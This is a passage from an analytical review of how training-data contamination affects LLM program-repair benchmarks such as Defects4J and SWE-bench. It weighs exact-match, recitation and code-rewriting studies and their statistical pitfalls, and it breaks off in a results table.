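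The plain match is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because a short fix can easily match by chance. As a rough guide, if models get about half of all five-token stretches right in code they probably haven't seen, as the 5-gram results suggest, a five-token fix might also match about half the time. If successive stretches are independent, a 20-token fix would match about 6% of the time and a 50-token fix about 0.1%. The true rates could be lower, because bugs tend to occur in less predictable code, or higher, because a repair prompt shows the faulty line and the fix often reuses most of it.

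Counting only correct patches raises the share further. A patch identical to the reference fix is always correct, so for a model that has memorised nothing:

P(match | correct) = P(match) / P(correct)

A model can often match the reference fix without having memorised it. When the bug is a `<=` that should be `<`, for example, nearly every correct patch will be the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no memorised fixes writes the reference fix in 30% of attempts and a different correct fix in 10%. Then 75% of its correct patches match the reference, which is close to the figure for GPT-3.5.

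One control is to compute the same share on bugs the model is unlikely to have seen. *RepairLLaMA* (2023) reports the counts for a version of CodeLlama-7b fine-tuned for program repair. On Defects4J, 124 of its 144 correct fixes (86%) matched the reference exactly, compared with 75 of 109 (69%) on HumanEval-Java and 15 of 20 (75%) on GitBug-Java. The baseline model matched on 11 of 13 (85%) on GitBug-Java. The 75% is based on only 20 fixes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 53% to 89%. But most of the matching on Defects4J evidently doesn't require memorisation. This agrees with RepairBench, where exact matches barely fell between Defects4J and GitBug-Java.

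The share of exact matches also depends heavily on whether one counts patches or bugs. *Towards Generating Functionally Correct Code Edits from Natural Language Issue Descriptions* (2023) reports that 3% of GPT-3.5's plausible patches (73 of 2,356) matched the reference exactly. For code-davinci-edit-001, 8.5% of plausible patches matched, but of the 151 bugs for which it produced at least one plausible patch, 32 (21%) had a patch that matched.

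Kong and colleagues' fuller study also tested existing detectors and found that they did badly, with most scoring below 0.5 on AUROC. This is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen memorised item above a randomly chosen item that the model has not memorised, so random guessing scores 0.5. These scores depend on how the researchers labelled the items, because there is no outside record of which fixes a model has memorised. More recently, *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) described detecting training data from a code model's behaviour as an open problem, and *TRACER* (2026) noted that it is often hard to tell contamination from generalisation with such methods.

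### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) introduces tests that also work on closed models. In the best known, the model receives a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and must name a file that the reference fix changes. OpenAI's o3 did this for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Liang and colleagues ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on several sets of tasks. The table gives the averages over the ten models, with a second column for issues that contain no file paths or import statements.

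| Tasks | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| 200 other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| 217 newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 39% |
| 245 issues from seven other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

Even the lowest figures show how often a model can guess the right file. An issue about Django's `ModelBackend.authenticate()` points fairly directly to the file with the authentication backends, at least for anyone who knows Django, so naming that file is not in itself a sign of memorisation. The evidence for memorisation is the 17-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and the newer issues, which widens to about 20 points when issues that reveal file paths are excluded.

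Liang and colleagues see evidence both that the models memorized particular tasks and that they are biased towards the projects in SWE-bench. The averages fit memorization much better than project bias. The models did no better on newer issues from SWE-bench's projects than on issues from other popular projects. General familiarity with SWE-bench's projects should have also helped with the newer issues.

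But the gap may have causes other than memorization. Newer issues may concern files that developers added or moved after the models were trained. Reviewers picked the SWE-bench Verified tasks partly for their clear issue texts, which could explain why models score slightly higher on them than on the rest of SWE-bench. The test set of other popular projects includes PyTorch, whose very large codebase gives models many more files to choose from. Liang and colleagues compared project sizes for two of their other test sets but not for this one.

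They also removed the functions that each fix changes and asked eight of the models to rewrite them, given the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also occur in the reference. For Claude Opus 4, this was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. For o3-mini, it did not exceed 4% on any of these sets. Some models evidently remember much more of this code than others. But most of a changed function is usually old code, so a model can score well by remembering the function as it was before the fix.

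A third test targets the fix more directly by giving the model only the code before a passage the fix changed and having it write what comes next. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.7% for o3-mini. One short match is enough for a task to count, and Liang and colleagues report no results on newer issues for this test, so the rate of chance matches is unknown.

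### Reciting tasks on request

The most extensive test, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 received each task's label, issue text, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns in which it could rephrase its questions, change the other model's instructions or write the opening words of that model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed about the task beyond what was in the prompt. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which human experts asked the questions.

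All three models reproduced reference fixes or exact details of the issue for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened, and some of the examples are much stronger evidence than others.

Given only the label django__django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash returned a close version of the issue and the complete fix, with the file path and line numbers. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns for valid usernames, so usernames can no longer end in a line break. The model couldn't have guessed this from the label, which doesn't mention usernames. The label includes the original GitHub pull request's number, so the model could have learned the connection from either GitHub or the benchmark.

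When asked to recall a change to the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a four-line condition word for word. The fix deletes those lines, so the model could have seen them in the older code. The question had already described the change as stopping an automatic conversion. The answer shows that the model remembers the old code in detail, but much less clearly that it remembers the fix.

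GPT-5.2 got a label and part of an issue title, which said that Django's login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It answered with the two lines that the developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference fix, but the developers put the lines after the code that looks for the username under an alternative name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, so its version would turn away users who log in that way.

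OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This is consistent with the models having seen less of the benchmark, but its fixes also tend to be longer, which makes them harder to reproduce in full even for a model that has seen them.

### Whether recall means inflated scores

A model gains from having seen a fix only if it would otherwise have failed. The Gemini example is the clearest case of recall, but having seen the fix probably helped the model very little on that task. The issue text, as Gemini recited it, gives the correct pattern, so the fix can be written from the issue alone. Such issues may be common. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches that an agent using GPT-4 wrote for SWE-bench tasks, in which the issue contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases.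 On such tasks, a model can match the reference patch without remembering it, and remembering it adds nothing. A model that remembers most of a fix could also fail the task by relying on that memory, as GPT-5.2's misplaced lines show.

In other cases exposure does seem to decide the result. One Django task has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI counts 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they looked almost impossible from the information given. If exposure explained all 31, it would have added about 6 points to the model's score on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That score was 11 to 25 points above GPT-5.2's scores on SWE-rebench in early 2026, so the 6 points would be between a quarter and just over half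 of the gap. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, or larger, because exposure may also have helped on ordinary tasks, where it is harder to notice.

*E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole codebases from a specification and measures how much of their code consists of 12-token sequences from the original project. These sequences made up more than half of Claude Fable 5's code in 30 of 186 tasks, and more than three quarters in 13. Here too, high overlap was far from a guarantee that the model solved the task. This result may not fully apply to small repairs, because a codebase needs many parts to work together, while one remembered line can be an entire repair.

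Changing the familiar text and seeing how repair rates respond is more informative than checking whether models repair more of the bugs they seem to remember. Short, obvious fixes are easier both to recite and to work out, so apparent memory and successful repair would go together even if memory never helped. De Koning and colleagues found that repair rates fell more after rewriting where the original code had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL), which suggests that NLL does track some real advantage.

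### What a low repair rate rules out

Some people also take modest scores as evidence that models have not memorised the fixes. In *ASAD*, Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026) present a debugging system that assigns more agents to harder bugs. Its highest repair rate on Defects4J was 32.5%. They argue that a model retrieving memorised solutions would repair nearly everything, so the models must have been reasoning.

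This rules out only complete memorisation, as Silva and Monperrus had already pointed out about similar scores. Suppose a model remembers a share *m* of the fixes and always succeeds on those bugs, and repairs the rest at a rate *r*. If the remembered bugs are otherwise no easier than the others, its overall repair rate is:

R = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*, so *m* = (R − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

An observed repair rate R of 32.5% is compatible with a model having remembered anywhere from none of the fixes, if it would repair 32.5% of unseen bugs, to 32.5% of them, if it could repair no unseen bugs. A model that would repair 25% of unseen bugs must have remembered 10% of the fixes to reach the same rate. Contamination would then have added 7.5 points, about half of the drops that RepairBench found between Defects4J and GitBug-Java.

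Majdoub and colleagues also rely on the low memorisation that Ramos and colleagues reported for the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, and conclude that such models treat established benchmarks much like unseen code. This conclusion fits Mistral 7B better than Llama 3.1 70B, whose NLL on Defects4J was about half its NLL on new Java code. It also does not cover DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, which ASAD also ran on Defects4J but Ramos and colleagues never measured.

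Their last argument is that ASAD consistently outperformed simpler set-ups with the same models, which they wouldn't expect if contamination drove the results. But how much a model recalls depends on the prompt, which is why OpenAI gave GPT-5 fifteen turns to vary its questions. A system that makes several attempts and sends failures back to the model could bring out more remembered fixes as well as better reasoning.

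## Rewriting known Java bugs without changing what they do

If a model repairs an old bug partly from memory, changing how the code looks should make the memory less useful. Several groups have therefore rewritten the faulty functions in Defects4J to look different but behave the same, bug included. They then compare a model's repair rates on the two versions, a method software engineers call metamorphic testing. Both versions contain the same bug, so the method avoids the main weakness of comparing an old benchmark with a new one, which is that their bugs differ.

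This invented function should keep a number between two limits, but it returns the lower limit when the number is too high:

```java
int clamp(int value, int low, int high) {
    if (value < low) {
        return low;
    } else if (value > high) {
        return low;
    }
    return value;
}
```

In the rewritten version, the function and its parameters have new names, and the `else if` has become an `if` nested inside an `else`:

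```java
int restrict(int number, int min, int max) {
    if (number < min) {
        return min;
    } else {
        if (number > max) {
            return min;
        }
    }
    return number;
}
```

Both versions give the same wrong answers and fail the same tests. The repair is also the same, but it is written `return high;` in one and `return max;` in the other. A model that memorised the first line and repeated it in the second function would produce code that doesn't compile.

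The hope is that the repair rate on rewritten code approximates the missing number from the causal question, which is how often the model would repair old bugs it hasn't seen. For this to work, the rewriting has to stop the memory from helping, and it must not make the bug harder for a model that never saw it. The observed drop is the sum of two parts:

R(original) − R(rewritten) = help from memory that the rewriting removes + difficulty that the rewriting adds

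The second part of the drop occurs because models can be brittle, meaning that harmless changes to their input make them fail. Researchers disagree mainly about how much each part contributes.

### Nine rewrites and seven models

De Koning and colleagues used nine rewrites. Three rename functions, parameters and local variables, using synonyms that GPT-4o-mini suggested. The other six turn `for` loops into `while` loops, swap the branches of an `if`, nest each `else if`, swap the two sides of `==`, do the same for comparisons such as `a > b`, and replace `i++` with `i += 1`. The software applies every rewrite wherever it can. Odd-looking code might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to memory, so all nine come from a list of rewrites that human raters had judged natural.

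Each model received the faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and the error trace. The researchers sent ten separate prompts for each version of each bug. Closed models had to return five patches per prompt, and open models had to return one. A prompt counted as a success if any of its patches passed all the tests. The success rates therefore can't be compared with RepairBench's, or between closed and open models.

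| Model | Benchmark | Bugs | Original | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Defects4J | 409 | 77.31% | 72.42% | −4.89 |
| GPT-4o | Defects4J | 349 | 65.93% | 61.92% | −4.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Defects4J | 279 | 57.17% | 51.36% | −5.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Defects4J | 201 | 44.38% | 36.07% | −8.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defects4J | 179 | 35.08% | 19.11% | −15.98 |
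| Mistral 7B | Defects4J | 110 | 25.64% | 18.73% | −6.91 |
| StarCoder 2 7B | Defects4J | 36 | 13.89% | 6.11% | −7.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GitBug-Java | 37 | 68.11% | 68.38% | +0.27 |
| GPT-4o | GitBug-Java | 17 | 50.59% | 52.35% | +1.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GitBug-Java | 15 | 55.33% | 46.67% | −8.67 |

All seven drops on Defects4J were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but no change on GitBug-Java was significant. Repair rates for some individual bugs changed far more than the averages. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired Jsoup-15 in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the rewritten code.

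### How the choice of bugs inflates the drop

The table includes only bugs that the model solved at least once in their original form. This selection produces part of the drop. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of repairing a bug, whichever version it gets. In ten attempts on the original, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time, and the bug is included only in those cases. Its average success rate in those cases is 15.4% on the original but still 10% on the rewritten version. The repair rate seems to fall by about 5 points even though the rewriting had no effect.

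This is regression to the mean. For a bug with a true success rate of *p* in both versions, and ten attempts, the expected size of the false drop is:

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰) − *p*

This effect approaches 10 points for bugs that the model hardly ever solves. It falls to 2.4 points for bugs the model solves 20% of the time and to almost nothing for those it solves half the time, so it mostly affects weak models. If StarCoder 2's 36 bugs were all equally hard for it, the effect would account for about 6 points of its 7.8-point drop. It can't account for all of Llama 3.1's 16-point drop, because it can never exceed 10 points.

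De Koning and colleagues report no correction for this, but an earlier master's thesis on the same experiment allows an estimate of the effect for the closed models. In *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair*, De Koning (2025) left out a bug only if each of the three closed models either always or never solved it in both versions, a rule that treats the two versions alike. On the remaining 401 bugs, the repair rate fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

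The totals in the two analyses match so closely that they almost certainly come from the same runs. GPT-4o's published drop of 4.01 points on 349 bugs means repairing 14 fewer bugs, while a drop of 2.5 points on 401 bugs means repairing 10 fewer. The way the researchers chose the bugs therefore explains about 29% of the published drop for GPT-4o and, by the same calculation, 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

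A small but real drop remains for all three models. The bugs that the thesis left out showed no change, and including them gives a drop over all 520 single-function bugs of 1.9 points for GPT-4o, 2.4 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In RepairBench, GPT-4o's pass rate was 15.3 points lower on GitBug-Java than on Defects4J. Even if GPT-4o's whole 1.9-point drop came from losing the benefit of memorised fixes, it would account for only about an eighth of that gap. The comparison is rough because the two studies prompted and scored the model differently, and because a rewritten bug may still trigger a memorised fix.

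### GitBug-Java as a control

The rewrites didn't lower the repair rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on GitBug-Java, which they should have done if they simply made code harder to repair. This is the study's best evidence that the models were using memory on Defects4J. It is slightly stronger than it looks, because the choice of bugs should also have produced a small false drop on GitBug-Java.

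But 37 and 17 bugs are very few. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, random variation between runs alone gives a margin of about 5 points either way for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7 for GPT-4o. Drops as large as those on Defects4J could easily have gone unnoticed. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 8.67 points on rewritten GitBug-Java bugs, a larger drop than on Defects4J, which is the opposite of what memorisation predicts. That result is no more reliable than the other two, because it comes from only 15 bugs and has a p-value of 0.074.

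The models may also have seen the GitBug-Java fixes. De Koning and colleagues give training cutoffs of October 2023 for both GPT-4o models and about November 2023 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest bugs in GitBug-Java are from October 2023. The models may still have seen these fixes less often than those in Defects4J, because such recent fixes had probably spread to fewer places.

### Whether familiar bugs fall further

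If repair rates drop because models can no longer use memorized code, the drop should be largest for the most familiar bugs. De Koning and colleagues tested this on the four open models, measuring familiarity by the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the original file. They took the half of the bugs with the lowest NLL, which are the most familiar, and correlated each bug's NLL rank with the change in its repair rate. A positive correlation means that the repair rate fell more for more familiar bugs.

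| Model | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.303 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.165 | 0.047 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.218 | 0.049 |
| StarCoder 2 7B | 0.401 | 0.080 |

All four correlations have the sign expected from memorisation, but they are modest. Familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in ranks for Gemma 2 and 3% for Llama 3.1 (the squared correlations). In de Koning's thesis, the correlation was significant only for Gemma 2, so the results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral seem to depend on details of the analysis.

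Leaving out the less familiar half of the bugs also matters, because for Gemma 2, Mistral and StarCoder 2 the drop grew again among the least familiar ones. De Koning and colleagues suggest that the models are uncertain about such code and so react strongly to small changes. This is plausible, but it would mean that part of the drop is unrelated to memory, and there is no obvious reason for that part to disappear for familiar bugs.

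The correlations have another possible explanation. Models may repair bugs in predictable code more often to begin with, and a higher repair rate has further to fall. The drops were indeed largest for the bugs that the models had repaired most reliably. The reported correlations don't adjust for the original repair rate.

Comparing the models gives little support to memorisation as the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B had by far the largest drop, but Ramos and colleagues had found only weak signs that it remembered Defects4J. They had found much stronger signs in Gemma 2 27B, but its drop was about half as large. Llama 3.1 also did worse after nearly every kind of rewrite, which looks more like a small model struggling with any change than like one that can no longer use particular memories.

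The weaker models generally lost more. After rewriting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o lost about 6% of their successful attempts, while Llama 3.1 lost 46%. The choice of bugs exaggerates this difference but probably doesn't account for all of it. Larger models tend to memorise more, so if lost memory were the main cause, one might expect them to lose more. But strong models may recognise the old bug even after rewriting, in which case their small drops would understate how much they remember.

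The study also examined which rewrites led to fewer repairs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, nesting an `else if` had the most consistent effect. Renaming alone rarely mattered, except for Gemma 2. This is a little surprising if memory is the cause, because names are the most distinctive part of a program's text. But de Koning's thesis, which used a different statistical test, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet particularly sensitive to combinations of renamings. Neither test can separate the effect of a rewrite from that of a more complicated function, because the software rewrites everything it can, and functions with many `else if`s therefore get many such rewrites.

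### A missing line in Lang-43

One bug gives better evidence of memory than the averages do. Lang-43 is in a Commons Lang function that reads quoted text. When the function meets an escaped quotation mark, it adds the mark to its output but doesn't move forward in the input. The calling code then processes the same mark again and again until the program runs out of memory. The reference fix adds a single line, marked here with a comment:

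```java
if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
    next(pos);  // added by the fix
    return appendTo == null ? null : appendTo.append(QUOTE);
}
```

After rewriting, the faulty code looks like this:

```java
if (isEscapingEnabled && QUOTE == c[beginning]) {
    return null == resultBuffer ? null : resultBuffer.append(QUOTE);
}
```

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in seven of ten attempts on the original and in none on the rewritten version. In all twenty attempts, it wrongly attributed the bug to a loop further down. Yet in six of the ten attempts on the original, it also repaired the faulty branch without explaining why. In the rewritten version, it changed that branch only once, and the change did not fix the bug. De Koning concludes that the model had memorised the fix.

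This conclusion is reasonable, but the model could also have copied the pattern from another branch of the same function, which calls `next(pos)` just before returning. But then it should have been able to copy it in the rewritten version too, which contains the same pattern under new names. The example is also not typical, because de Koning chose it from the small number of bugs with a significant change. Across the three closed models, there were 18 significant falls on individual Defects4J bugs and 4 significant rises.

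### Defects4J-Trans and harsher rewrites

*Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, reports much larger drops on a dataset called Defects4J-Trans. To make it, they applied five rewrites to 438 single-function bugs. They renamed variables, swapped `for` and `while` loops, turned `switch` statements into chains of `if`s, added double negations to conditions, and inserted up to three pieces of code that can never run, such as a block under `if (false)`.

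They tested 11 open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, generated 200 patches per bug, and checked by hand which of the patches that passed the tests were correct. On average, a model correctly repaired 78.3 of the original bugs and 39.6 of the rewritten ones, a fall of 49.48%. The number of bugs with at least one patch that passed the tests fell by 42.90%. Correct repairs fell least for Speechless-CodeLlama (38.32%) and most for StarChat2 (67.39%).

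Li and colleagues mainly read this as poor generalisation. Many of the failed patches changed the inserted dead code or the double negations instead of the bug, which suggests that the models had not understood the program. But the standard prompt contained two example repairs and no failing test, so the models had to find the bug from the function's code. `if (false)` looks like a possible bug there, and a model that had never seen Defects4J would probably change it too.

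Harsher rewrites may also explain why these drops are much larger than the ones De Koning and colleagues found. De Koning and colleagues avoided unnatural code, and they cite an earlier study of neural repair models in which unnatural rewrites caused a quarter of the changes in outcome.

But one of Li and colleagues' explanations, that larger models overfitted more to the original dataset, comes close to memorisation. It would require the models to have learned something specific to Defects4J, most likely by seeing it in training. Correct repairs fell by 42.86% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and by 52.13% for the 33-billion version, and the two sizes of OpenCodeInterpreter showed a similar pattern. This evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and the trend is the opposite of the one in the comparison between weak and strong models above.

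Li and colleagues then gave more information to the four models with the weakest results. Adding the failing test and its error message raised the average number of correct repairs on the rewritten bugs from 32 to 58, and using the bug report instead raised it to 67.75. The same models had averaged 75 on the original code without this help. A bug report explains what is wrong, but it is also public text that appeared alongside the original fix, so it could help the models recall that fix, which the rewriting was meant to prevent. They didn't test the original code with the extra information, so it is unclear how large the drop would be if the models had it for both versions.

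### One model in three repair systems

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRepair*, used Defects4J-Trans to check their own repair system for contamination. CausalRepair removes irrelevant parts of the failing test, records which statements in the program led to the failure, and gives this information to a language model, which can revise its patch after each failed attempt. They compared it with ReinFix, an earlier repair system, and with a baseline that only prompts the model. All three used DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the number of single-function bugs that each repaired correctly, out of 483. (Li and colleagues counted 438, and it isn't clear why the totals differ.)

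| System | Original | Defects4J-Trans | Fall in correct repairs | Fall in plausible repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRepair | 313 | 289 | 8% | 11% |
| ReinFix | 236 | 200 | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 146 | 97 | 34% | 12% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is unlikely to be the only reason for CausalRepair's results, which seems right but is a weak claim. They also argue that Defects4J-Trans is safer because it came out in October 2024, after DeepSeek-V3's training cutoff. The rewritten code was not available for training, but the original bugs and their fixes had been public for years, so a model could still have memorised how to repair them.

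The three systems share a model and therefore the same training data, so if rewriting removed a fixed number of memorised repairs, all three should lose about the same number. Instead, they lost 24, 36 and 49. Good information about the failure may make memory unnecessary. CausalRepair may use it to repair bugs that the model alone repairs only from memory. But the same information also protects against brittleness. CausalRepair highlights statements that ran and contributed to the failure, which excludes the dead code that distracted models in Li and colleagues' study.

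For DeepSeek-V3 alone, the rewriting reduced how often patches were correct much more than how often they passed the tests. Of its plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests, 78% were correct on the original code and 59% on the rewritten code. This drop is what one would expect if the model could no longer recall the reference fixes, since those are correct as well as plausible. However, the share of plausible patches that were correct did not fall for ReinFix and rose slightly for CausalRepair.

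CausalRepair correctly repaired 73 of 132 single-function bugs (55%) in GitBug-Java, compared with 65% of the original Defects4J bugs and 60% of the rewritten ones. It repaired 70.5% of the bugs in a small set from after October 2021 and 72.4% in another from after March 2023. The bugs in both small sets come from projects that are also in Defects4J, such as jsoup and Commons Lang. DeepSeek-V3 could have been trained on all of these fixes, so the results don't measure performance on unseen bugs.

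### From renamed bugs to new programs

*BloomAPR* (Ma, Shin and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond rewriting with a series of tests that move gradually away from the original bugs. The stages take their names from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals used in education. "Remember" uses 217 original Defects4J bugs. "Understand" renames functions and variables, using either meaningless hashes or alternative names from GPT-4o. For "Apply", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote small new programs with similar bugs. For "Analyze", GPT-4o put bugs with the same root causes into real projects.

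A 2026 revision of the study tests two repair agents, ChatRepair and CigaR, with six models each, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Coder. The table gives the lowest and highest share of bugs with a plausible patch among the 12 combinations.

| Stage | Bugs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember: original code | 217 | 53.9% | 83.0% |
| Understand: names replaced with hashes | 217 | 21.7% | 57.6% |
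| Understand: names rephrased | 217 | 28.1% | 55.8% |
| Apply: new small programs | 217 | 72.4% | 94.5% |
| Analyze: real projects | 104 | 2.9% | 23.1% |

Renaming lowered the plausible-patch rate for every combination, and all 24 drops were statistically significant. Replacing names with hashes removes their meaning, whereas rephrasing them keeps at least some of it. If the drops came mainly from the loss of meaning, rephrasing should have done clearly less damage, but neither method was consistently worse. This fits the idea that the agents relied on the familiar names themselves. It isn't decisive, because some of the rephrased names could be misleading, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

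They also found a case in which memory seems to have prevented a repair. With GPT-3.5, both agents kept producing the original fix for the bug Compress-7 after its functions had been renamed, and they kept restoring the old function names even after receiving the compiler errors. Kong and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they changed code so that the old fix no longer applied. A model that repeats an outdated fix may do worse on rewritten code than a model that never saw the bug, so the drop in repairs after rewriting can be larger than the original benefit of having seen the bug.

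The agents did better on the small new programs than on the original bugs, although nobody had published the new programs. Each one fits in a single file, has few dependencies and comes with generated tests that are easy to pass. The tests for the program based on the bug Cli-2 use only the input `$HOME`, and a patch passed even though it handled other commands wrongly. Ma and colleagues checked a sample of 50 bugs by hand for all 12 combinations. On average, the agents had correctly repaired only 43.5% of the sample, whereas they had produced plausible patches for an average of 87.56% of all 217 bugs.

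The low scores in real projects don't show the effect of unfamiliarity either. ChatRepair and CigaR work from extracted pieces of code and can't explore a whole project. In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues used SWE-agent, which can, with three models on 190 Python tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Its plausible-patch rates were between 31.6% and 61.1% on the original tasks, and between 57.9% and 72.1% on bugs with the same root causes in other real projects. The newly made bugs in real projects were therefore harder than the originals in the Java experiment, but mostly easier in the Python one. The kind of bug and the agent's access to the code evidently matter more here than whether a model could have seen the fix.

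Renaming still reduced the scores in this second experiment, to between 24.2% and 49.0% with hashes and between 23.7% and 55.3% with rephrased names.

### Separating lost memory from brittleness

A model can do worse on a rewritten bug even if it never saw the original. Programmers write `c[start] == QUOTE` much more often than `QUOTE == c[start]`, and they seldom nest an `if` where an `else if` would do. A model trained on ordinary code has seen more of the usual forms, so it will probably handle them better in any program. *HEJ-Robust* (Yang, 2026) uses almost the same design, with eight rewrites of the HumanEval-Java bugs, only to test how robust repair models are.

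The problem also predates today's models. De Koning cites a test of four neural repair models that were not large language models. Even the most robust one failed on rewritten code in 20% of the cases where it had repaired the original.

A small trial by Ma and colleagues suggests that very minor changes may be enough to make repairs fail. They took three bugs for which all 12 combinations of agent and model had produced a plausible patch, and added or removed comments without changing the code. The agents then failed to produce a plausible patch in 70 of 144 runs. When the only change was to add ordinary explanatory comments, which left all the original text in place, they still failed in 14 of 36 runs. Some of these failures were probably due to chance, because choosing bugs that every combination had solved makes regression to the mean likely, and Ma and colleagues report no repeat runs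 with unchanged code.

To isolate memory, researchers need to apply the same rewrites to bugs that the model hasn't seen. Brittleness should lower the repair rate on those bugs too, and subtracting that drop leaves an estimate of the part due to memory:

[R(seen, original) − R(seen, rewritten)] − [R(unseen, original) − R(unseen, rewritten)]

With GitBug-Java as the unseen bugs, De Koning and colleagues' results give 5.2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.8 for GPT-4o and −2.9 for GPT-4o-mini. The small samples and the overlap with the training data make these estimates too uncertain to show much. The calculation also assumes that rewriting makes both sets of bugs harder by the same amount, which may be false if, for example, one set has longer functions with more places to rewrite. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* avoids the overlap by using fresh issues as its control.

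De Koning proposes a cleaner experiment, in which researchers train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the benchmark, and test both on the original and rewritten bugs. The difference between the two models on the original bugs would measure the effect of contamination. The drop from original to rewritten bugs for the model trained without the benchmark would measure brittleness. Any advantage the exposed model kept on the rewritten bugs would come from memorized fixes that still helped, while a disadvantage would mean that it was repeating old fixes that no longer worked.

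## Rewriting whole repositories, with fresh issues as a control

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues use a better control than GitBug-Java, and they test agents on Python projects instead of single Java functions. Their software, SchrodingerRepo, disguises a project without changing what it does. They ran agents with and without the disguise on SWE-bench Verified and on 110 issues that postdate the tested model's release. The disguise lowered every model's repair rate on SWE-bench Verified but did not change the rate on the fresh issues.

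### What the models recalled without any code

Chen and colleagues first checked what the models already knew about each SWE-bench Verified task. Human experts split the issue text into pieces of information and ordered them from general to specific. Each model started with the task's label and a few general pieces, and received more in each round. It never saw the project's files, the reference fix or the tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details in the model's answer that the prompts hadn't yet included.

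Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. Each recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% is more convincing, because the 65% includes tasks where the model named only an affected file or symbol. Liang and colleagues found that models could name a correct file for about half of newer issues, which the models are less likely to have seen. The experts' hints also accumulated, so a capable model could have worked out some repairs instead of recalling them. Asking the same questions about fresh issues would have shown how often this happens.

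### Four levels of disguise

At Level 1, one language model rewords the issue, another checks that no requirement was lost, and a human engineer reviews the result.

Level 2 renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. It replaces each word consistently, so if Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. A translator converts everything the agent reads, including the issue, into the new names and converts the agent's commands back, so the files on disk don't change.

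Level 3 reorders the functions and classes within a file, except where one has to come before another. Level 4 uses a language model to rewrite the code around the bug without changing what the code does. To save computing time, the researchers applied Level 3 only to files that the reference fix changes, and Level 4 only to the code most closely tied to that fix.

They kept a Level 3 or Level 4 version only if the previously passing tests still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and confirmed that the issue was the same and the agent had equivalent information. When the agent finishes, the software compares its files with the original project to produce an ordinary patch, which counts as a fix if it passes the usual SWE-bench tests. The main weakness of these checks is that they can miss a change in behaviour that no test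 covers.

### Repair rates under the disguise

All the models used the same simple agent, mini-swe-agent, which could take up to 250 actions per task. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, and only with all four levels together.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Definitions reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
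| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
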